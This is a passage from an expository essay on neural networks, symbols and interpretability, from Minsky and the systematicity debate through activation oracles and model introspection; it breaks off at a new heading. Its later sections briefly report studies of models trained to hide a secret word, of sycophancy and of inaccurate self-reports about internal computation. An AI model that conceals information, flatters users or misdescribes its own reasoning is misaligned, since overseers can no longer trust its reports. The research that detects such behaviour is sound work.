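So a citation from this model is weak evidence of where an answer came from. The experiment doesn't show that more than half of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers planted the phrases to elicit unfaithful citations. An isolated phrase at the end of a relevant document could also look like genuine, if clumsy, support. And the researchers tested only one model, from 2024. Wallat and colleagues suggest a more direct test, changing the relevant information in the cited document to see whether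 the model changes its answer or uses other evidence, but they did not carry it out.

Others have run similar experiments to study conflicts between retrieved text and knowledge in the weights. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and found that question-answering models often still gave the answer they had memorized. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested six newer language models on more than 1,200 questions, using passages they had altered to contain errors. The models abandoned their own correct answer for the wrong one in the passage more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the error was extreme or when they had assigned a high probability to their original answer.

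When a retrieved passage conflicts with what the network learned in training, the network doesn't consistently follow either one, so a log of retrieved passages can't show which produced a particular answer. An experimenter can find out by changing the passage and checking whether the answer changes. A separate store makes this easy, because the experimenter can alter one entry and leave the rest of the system as it was. Training the network without the stored facts may also reduce the conflict, since the network then learns less that could contradict the store. That could be part of why Co-LMLM only rarely misused a fact it had retrieved, even though it often retrieved the wrong entry.

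## Combining networks with symbols

Minsky thought a capable machine would need both networks and symbols, and he dismissed the quarrel between their supporters as "only a transient concern in contemporary scientific politics". He was less sure how to join the two, and one of the open problems he listed was how a node in a network could "refer" to other nodes, so that the network could describe how the parts of a thing fit together. Two critics of connectionism had already based a more ambitious argument on a similar difficulty.

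### The argument from systematicity

Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn centered their case against networks as models of the mind on this property. They called it systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. People who had learned English from an enormous phrase book would lack systematicity, because they could memorize any entry without learning the rest.

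Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This systematicity is easy to explain if both sentences consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, so thoughts must also have parts, in what they called a language of thought. A network might have one node for the thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John. The researcher's labels for these nodes suggest a connection, but they have no effect on the network, which could have one node without the other. Such a network could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or draw such inferences only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week.

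A network could have one unit for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if these units are indivisible, they are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle".

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a computer, but they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes this as a dilemma: a connectionist theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

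Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that networks are not systematic is different from Minsky's complaint that they are opaque, and answering one would not answer the other. A phrase book is legible, since anyone can read each entry, but it is not systematic. A network could be systematic, combining the same parts in every possible arrangement, and still store them as numbers that nobody can interpret.

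Their argument is also incomplete, because it shows that a network can have arbitrary holes in its abilities but not that a trained network will. Experiments are needed to find out whether training fills the holes.

### Encoding "Mary gave Jack the book"

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered the challenge with a way for networks to represent structure. He treated a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler, and represented every role and every filler by a list of numbers. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies each number in f by each number in r, which gives the tensor product f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

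s = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Minsky's example "Mary gave Jack the book" has three roles, leaving the verb aside. With some small made-up lists, the bindings are:

| Role | Filler | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Giver (1, 1, 0) | Mary (1, 2) | (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) |
| Recipient (0, 1, 1) | Jack (3, 1) | (0, 3, 3) and (0, 1, 1) |
| Object (1, 0, 1) | The book (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0) |

Adding the three bindings gives (3, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 1), so six units with these activities represent the sentence. "Jack gave Mary the book" has the same fillers and roles but gives (5, 4, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Adding the fillers alone would give (6, 3) for both sentences.

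Finding out who received the book requires an "unbinding" list. Multiplying this list by the recipient role, number by number, and adding the products must give 1, while doing the same with either of the other two roles must give 0. Here the list is (−½, ½, ½). Applied to (3, 4, 5), it gives −1.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 3, and applied to (2, 3, 1), it gives −1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result, (3, 1), represents Jack.

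Smolensky proved that this recovers every filler exactly if the role lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A simpler method decodes with the role's own list, but then similar roles interfere with each other. In this example it returns (9, 4), which is twice Jack plus Mary plus the book. Exact decoding requires at least as many role units as there are roles to keep apart. The number of binding units is the length of a role list times the length of a filler list, so 100 role units and 1,000 filler units require 100,000 binding units.

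This answers the objection about indivisible units, because "Jack as recipient" and "Jack as giver" both contain Jack's numbers as a factor. But Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a written sentence are present whenever the sentence is, while Jack's list, (3, 1), appears nowhere among the six activities. They also objected that nothing about a network forces it to use tensor products. The first objection seems weak, since a later layer could recover Jack's list by multiplying and adding, which layers already do. The second is stronger, because Smolensky had shown that networks can be systematic, but not that they must be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it had generally been unclear whether his model and several others met the challenge.

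The method does little by itself to answer Minsky's complaint. Nobody could look at 3, 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1 and see that Jack has the book. Smolensky observed that tensor products are generally "even more visually opaque" than the patterns they combine. A designer who chose the lists can decode them, but someone studying a trained network does not know whether it uses roles at all, or what they are and which numbers represent them.

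### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Researchers can now test whether ordinary training produces this kind of structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. In most of them, one part turned the list into a single vector and another part produced the answer from it. The researchers then fitted an equation to the vectors:

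E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here the fillers are letters, the roles are positions, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The network's own vector was replaced with the one from the equation to test whether the second part of the network still gave the right answer.

When each role recorded a letter's position from both ends, the answer for networks that reversed lists was right at least 99.98 percent of the time in each of ten training runs. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, and counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense for reversing. An equation that ignored order failed. With positions from both ends, average accuracy was at least 97.3 percent across all three tasks and four kinds of network.

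This formula is quite rigid, whereas a flexible enough one could imitate almost anything. For example, if positions are counted from the left, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. The formula did worse when roles were defined by neighboring letters, even though it then had 729 roles to adjust instead of 21.

McCoy and colleagues also found this structure in seven large language models. By editing a model's vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make the model behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. When they fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. That generalization would have no basis in a network with a separate, unrelated unit for every combination of word and role, so it is fairly direct evidence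 against the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected.

The equation makes part of a trained network readable, but only because the researchers guessed suitable roles. It contains all the information the rest of the network needs, but it may contain more, so it does not prove that the network uses those exact roles. It also does not explain how the network computes its vectors.

### A network that feeds a logical program

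Designers can attach a network to a program that already has symbols, instead of looking for symbols inside the network. In 2018, Robin Manhaeve and colleagues described DeepProbLog, in which a network supplies probabilities to a logical program. In one task, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The program contains a rule that a person can read: if the first image shows a and the second shows b, the sum is a + b. The network identifies the digit in each image.

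Suppose the images show 3 and 5, and the label is 8. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8. It gives the second 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 0. The program adds up the ways of getting 8:

P(8) = P(3)·P(5) + P(8)·P(0) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise this total. Reading the images as 3 and 5 contributes 0.54 of the 0.58, so that reading gets 93 percent of the credit, and reading them as 8 and 0 gets the other 7 percent. The network can learn to recognize single digits this way without seeing a label for one. Minsky had complained that credit is hard to assign inside a network, and here the rule assigns part of it. Because the rule is separate from the network, a programmer can also extend it to longer numbers without retraining the network to recognize digits.

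A person can inspect the rule, the digits the network outputs and every step from those digits to the sum, but the network that turns pixels into digits is as opaque as before.

A network can also misread the digits and still get all the sums right. In 2023, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues called such cases reasoning shortcuts. Suppose the training examples contain only 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 still gets the right totals, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Its logic is correct, but its symbols no longer match the digits it was shown. Adding pairs of identical digits to the training examples fixes this, because a network that misreads 4 will also get 4 + 4 wrong. In messier tasks, it is harder to know which examples are missing.

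### A network that proposes and a program that checks

A logical program can also check a network's output. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in 2024, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Its symbolic engine first deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that isn't enough, its language model adds a point or line, and the engine tries again.

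For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have sides of the same three lengths, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. One could add infinitely many points, and the model predicts which one will be useful. The engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the model.

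The finished proof lists every deduction and the facts on which it depends. When Trinh's team traced one proof backwards, they found that it never used one of the olympiad problem's conditions, so the system had proved a more general theorem. Minsky wanted this kind of access, which lets a person or program examine the parts of an old result and change one to get a new result. But the proof doesn't show why the model suggested adding a particular point, because those reasons remain in its weights.

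AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and reinforcing the approaches that led to proofs the kernel accepted. At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Some of the solutions took up to three days.

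The kernel's strictness matters because a network can learn patterns that only look reliable. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a system that generalizes from examples might well extend the pattern to every n. But for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The kernel would not accept the general claim no matter how many examples supported it.

Lean can also check research mathematics. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help verifying a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he still had small doubts about the difficult argument. A group led by Johan Commelin finished translating the proof into Lean in 2022, and the kernel accepted it. People wrote that proof, but the kernel applies the same test to a proof from a network, so nobody has to trust the network or retrace its search to accept the theorem.

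Any other proof in Lean can then use the theorem. The result is therefore accessible in Minsky's sense, but the network's skill that produced it is not. A mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still has to study the proof.

Checking also has limits. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. And no program can verify most decisions, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia, the way Lean verifies a proof.

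### Variables that form inside language models

Language models may also develop something like symbols without being connected to a symbolic program. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the language model Llama3-70B continues simple patterns. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. After "cat dog cat" and "cup road cup", "sun tree" should continue with "sun". This pattern is ABA, and other prompts used ABB. The researchers chose the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

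They identified three kinds of attention head that do most of the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in each example. In "cat dog cat", the third word matches the first, so these heads represent it as an A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the variables from the finished examples to predict that the next one will also be an A.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "sun".

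To separate the variable from the word, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB). The third word is "cat" in both, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied a head's activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt and measured how far the model's preference shifted from "sun" to "tree". If the scores for "sun" and "tree" changed from 8 and 5 to 6 and 7, the effect would be (7 − 6) − (5 − 8) = 4. Relatively few heads had large effects, and these occurred in the layers and at the words the explanation predicted.

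The researchers then switched off heads, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off heads with small effects in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them to get the same drop. They also found that the symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the well-known induction heads that copy literal sequences, since the scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.13.

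Together, these experiments are good evidence that the model uses variables for this task, but they don't show that it reasons this way in general. The variables are also imperfect, because the abstraction and induction heads both carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

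Researchers can inspect these variables only through experiments, as with the circuits for arithmetic. No weight in the model has the label "A".

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked where such variables come from. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small on similar patterns. To test for a variable, they changed the activity at the third word of an example from its typical ABA value to its typical ABB value, or the reverse, and measured how often the answer changed to match, which they called the flip rate.

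The flip rate was close to zero with only 200 different training examples and 100 percent with 100,000 or more. It also rose with vocabulary size. Networks that had just learned the task had a flip rate of 5 percent with 100 words and close to 100 percent with 500 or more. With 100 words but ten rules instead of two, the rate was 95 percent.

In another experiment, some words always had role A during training and others always had role B. When every word was fixed to one role, the networks still answered almost perfectly on similar prompts, but the flip rate fell to nearly zero. They had learned which word went with which role instead of learning the rule. Networks trained this way on a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. High accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a network has formed the concept.

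The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that seemed useful for handling symbols, and flip rates stayed at about 90 percent or higher. Even a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps. This counts against Minsky's view that such networks would need extra architecture to form abstractions, since varied data was enough in these experiments.

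The tasks were small and artificial, and the networks did not reproduce everything found in Llama. They formed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule differently, by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidate words. Nobody yet knows how the perceptron does it. Li and Webb can change its answer by changing the variable, but they can't explain the rest of the calculation.

### How transparent are symbols?

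All these arrangements seem more trustworthy when their symbolic part is larger, but this assumes that people can understand symbols, an assumption Minsky did not make. For example, a program might hold that round things with stalks are apples and that apples are edible. Someone then adds a sensible rule, "IF it hangs from a tree, THEN it has a stalk". The program now concludes that a glass ball on a Christmas tree is edible, because the ball is round and hangs from a tree. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and the mistake appears only when the rules are combined.

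A problem is easy to find among three rules but harder to find among thousands. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule-based system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed every year, and that the system was becoming increasingly difficult to modify. That many rules form more than 19 million pairs, and rules can also interact in longer chains. The engineers could still read any rule, but that didn't tell them what would happen if they changed it.

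A rule can also leave out the reason for it. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for treating bacterial infections, could list the rules behind its advice. But when William Clancey tried to use it for teaching, he found that the rules often omitted the knowledge that justified them. One rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but didn't mention that the drug can permanently discolor growing teeth. A doctor who knew this could decide when a severe infection justified the risk, but MYCIN lacked the information to do so. Its explanations accurately described what the program did, but they were too shallow to help a student much.

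The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in mathematics is a more extreme case. The question is whether one can color every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The symbolic rules are simple. For 3, 4 and 5, one condition requires at least one of them to be red, and another requires at least one to be blue. A reader can also see how a particular coloring might fail. Since 625² + 7,800² and 5,180² + 5,865² both equal 7,825², a coloring with 625 and 7,800 red and 5,180 and 5,865 blue leaves no color for 7,825. But there are about 10^2,355 ways to color the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and the proof has to show that every one of them fails.

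The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of 200 terabytes. At 2,000 characters a page and a page a minute, reading it without stopping would take about 190,000 years. Computer programs have checked the proof, and other researchers had formally verified one of those programs, so there is little reason to doubt the result. Yet the proof offers no short explanation of why the limit is 7,825. Like the long lists that Minsky's counting notation made unnecessary, it has many meaningful small steps but no known intermediate concepts that would let a person grasp the whole.

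Symbols still have an advantage over weights. A reader can pick any line of the 200 terabytes and determine exactly what it means and whether it follows, whereas a single weight in a large network usually means nothing by itself. Symbolic systems are therefore easier to check, and small ones are easier to understand, but large ones can be as hard to explain as a network.

### Rudin's case for readable models

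In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop trying to explain opaque models used in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, and use models they can read instead. She wrote that an explanation produced by a separate, simpler model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the original and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for about one person in ten, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

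Rudin also denied that opaque models are generally more accurate. To estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, courts in parts of the United States use COMPAS, a commercial program that can use more than 130 factors. Its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and her colleagues used a learning algorithm to find a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

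These rules are readable but not necessarily fair. Anyone can see that they treat a man of 20 differently from a woman of the same age with the same record, and a defense lawyer can object to that or point out that the court has miscounted the offenses. With COMPAS, a typing error in one of the factors could change the score without anybody noticing.

Rudin gave a general reason to expect such models to exist. When data are noisy, many different models usually predict about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. This argument is plausible for a table of ages and prior offenses, where each column has a clear meaning. It is much less convincing for photographs or text, where the inputs are pixels or fragments of words and no short list of rules predicts nearly as well as a large network. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a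 decision by showing similar parts of training images. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that such a network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's, so the apparent explanation can mislead.

The philosopher Alex London objected to the demand for explanations. He argued that careful evidence that a treatment is safe and effective matters more than knowing how it works, and noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain it. His argument is strong when researchers can test a system on the same kinds of cases it will handle in use. It is weaker when conditions change, because a network that has learned a misleading pattern can pass every test until the pattern no longer holds. Pomerleau's steering network failed this way when it reached the bridge.

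Readable models may also help people less than one would expect. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

That experiment is a reason to test how people use a model, but not much reason to hide how it works. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well. This seems right for decisions based on a few meaningful facts, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell the opaque model. The proposal gives no guidance when no readable model performs nearly as well, which is usually the case for the tasks people now give to language models.

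## Using one system to describe another

When no readable model can do a task well, people can still use a second system to describe an opaque model that can. Minsky thought brains had evolved something similar because they couldn't read their own networks.

### Agents that model other agents

In the 1990 essay, Minsky compared some of the mind's agents to miniature scientists. Such an agent might have a few direct connections into another network, but it would mostly observe what that network does and generalize from it. Its model could be "defective, or even entirely wrong", as long as it was useful often enough. Minsky saw little point in a perfect model, which would only duplicate the original. A rough one, built from concepts the observing agent already has, would be simpler and more useful.

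The essay refers to *6.12 Internal Communication*, a section of *The Society of Mind* that explains why agents can't simply look inside one another. High-level agencies can't make sense of the details inside low-level ones, because they summarize goals and plans in symbols that differ from the signals controlling the low-level agencies. Minsky thought this was why people can't explain how they balance on a bicycle. He added that the smallest agencies are the hardest to translate because they have too few meanings. For example, his agent Add only switches on two other agents, Get and Put.

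Agents can use one another without this understanding. In *16.7 Exploitation*, another section of the book, an agent called Thirst knows that cups hold water but can't find or reach for one. It has to rely on the agents Find and Get, knowing only what they seem to do.

People may explain their own behavior in much the same way. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their choices. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

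Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by drawing on general beliefs about why anyone makes such choices. In another experiment, people judged a job applicant and then estimated how much each fact about her had influenced their judgment. Their estimates closely matched outsiders' guesses but mostly didn't match the actual influence. Such explanations can still be correct if the general belief happens to fit the case, but then a stranger's explanation would be just as good.

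### Predicting an answer and finding its cause

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

The apple unit shows why the difference matters. The rule "round and has a stalk" correctly predicts every answer the trained unit gives. But suppose an engineer lowers the unit's threshold from 1 to 0.9. The weights are 0.4 for "red" and 0.5 for "round", so a red ball scores 0.9 and the unit now classifies it as an apple. The engineer could not have predicted this from the rule, because it leaves out the weight on "red".

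Minsky's way around opacity requires only a description that predicts behavior. The agent Thirst gets water if the agent Get behaves as Thirst predicts, whatever happens inside Get. But his argument that opacity limits growth requires a description that identifies causes, because a system can't assign credit or revise an old hypothesis without knowing which part produced the result. Agents that model each other only from outside could therefore cooperate well but repair one another only by trial and error. Minsky did not point out this gap, which affects what modern versions of his idea can achieve.

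### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the MLPs of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages in which each token had a number from 0 to 10 showing how strongly a neuron responded, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the neuron's activity on other passages using only that description.

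The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Suppose a neuron's activity on five words is 0, 0, 9, 1 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Both lists average 2. For each word, multiply the two differences from that average; the products add up to 52. The squared differences add up to 62 for the actual activity and 48 for the predictions, so the correlation is 52/√(62 × 48), or about 0.95. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

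Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of these highly rated descriptions more strictly. They checked whether a neuron labelled "years", for instance, responded to years and to nothing else. They also changed neurons' activity to see whether this affected how the model handled the labelled concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

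A description can score well and still fail these tests. Some of the scoring passages activated the neuron especially strongly, so a label could score well by describing those passages even if it missed the neuron's weaker responses to something else. Heap and colleagues found that labels for random networks can score about as well as labels for trained ones, which points to a more basic limit. The score measures how well a label predicts a neuron's activity, whether or not the network uses that neuron for anything.

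### Activation oracles

A label describes one neuron or feature in general, but people often want to know what a model is representing at a particular moment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

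h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (0, 2) and v is (30, 40), the formula shrinks v from a length of 50 to a length of 2, the same as h. This gives (1.2, 1.6), which is added to h, and the oracle continues with the sum, (1.2, 3.6). Activations from different layers can vary greatly in size, and the rescaling puts them on the same scale.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as what tone to use, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the remaining 600,000 or so, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the point where the activations came from. Researchers can produce any number of these prediction examples from ordinary text without anyone labeling them.

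One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favorite food. The oracle was right about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the text contained no answers to copy, and untrained versions of the open models scored only about 5 percent.

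In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) got much worse results from the oracles. About half of the 77 answers they graded for vagueness were vague or generic. They also suspected that many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words from the activations and bases its answer on them. If a model has just written "modular arithmetic", an oracle can report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty.

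To rule this out, they gave a model math problems that were either complete or missing a measurement, and collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both cases. Only the model's situation differed between the two versions of each fragment. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of 53 fragments and never identified the missing information. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

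An oracle can also give a correct answer from facts it has already learned, without relying on the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes an attempt to find out what Chinese models have learned about censored subjects. An oracle built from the same model has learned the same facts, and in the tests by Jakkli and colleagues, oracles sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

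*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the poor results to the oracles' tendency to answer "no". In a test for sycophancy (a model adjusting its answer to please the user), the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time. But when examples were ranked by how strongly the oracle leaned toward "yes", a sycophantic example ranked above an ordinary one in 83 percent of pairs. The tendency to answer "no" can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same kind of ranking in their own sycophancy test, and the oracle scored only 60 percent.

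Bauer and colleagues improved the training, mainly by writing questions about what a model would do next that were hard to answer from the preceding text. The new oracles were less vague but still often invented details. Asking the same question several times helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed, the answer was right 94.3 percent of the time, but this happened in only about a fifth of cases.

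### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, and nobody knows the full content of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem by training two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other uses only the description to produce an approximate copy, ĥ. Their score is

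FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the descriptions are no more help than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect copies. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In principle, the two networks could do this with a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, and the copies got only slightly worse. So the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

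The researchers also tested a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, but it gives evidence about what causes the model's output, which a prediction score can't provide.

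The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and training did not make these less common. They are more reliable about general themes than about details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the network writing the descriptions is itself a black box and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Minsky's miniature scientists would have the same weakness if they were opaque networks too.

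### Models that report on themselves

A model might describe its own activations without a separate oracle, but it could make up the description. Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1, which did not match the circuit it used for addition. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counted a self-report as genuine only if it was accurate, would change if the internal state it described were changed, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier output.

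Lindsey tested this by putting a known concept into a model's activations. To get a pattern for "dust", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern at one layer, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

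Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models and scored detection separately. The table gives the rates at each model's best layers.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms with no injection |
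|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Not scored separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The absence of false alarms matters because a model that often claimed to notice something would sometimes be right by luck. Thirty trials is a small sample, though, since a model that raised false alarms 10 percent of the time would still have about a 4 percent chance of raising none. Some other models Lindsey tested, including versions trained to avoid refusals, often raised false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant they had been trained to be, which suggests that this later training brings out most of the ability.

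When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. If it could read the content of the injected pattern, its mistakes should be related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

The detection may also be less specific than it looks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold. This rule would detect many injections without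 representing anything about the model's thoughts.

In small models, the effect may be only a tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a concept into a Llama model with eight billion weights made it more likely to answer "yes" to the question about injected thoughts. The model also became more likely to answer "yes" to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and this general shift accounted for the whole increase. Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for such a shift and found none. Lederman and Mahowald found a partial one in Qwen. At one setting, Qwen reported in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

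In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before that point, it said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a genuine self-report should, but the answer was wrong because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

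### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

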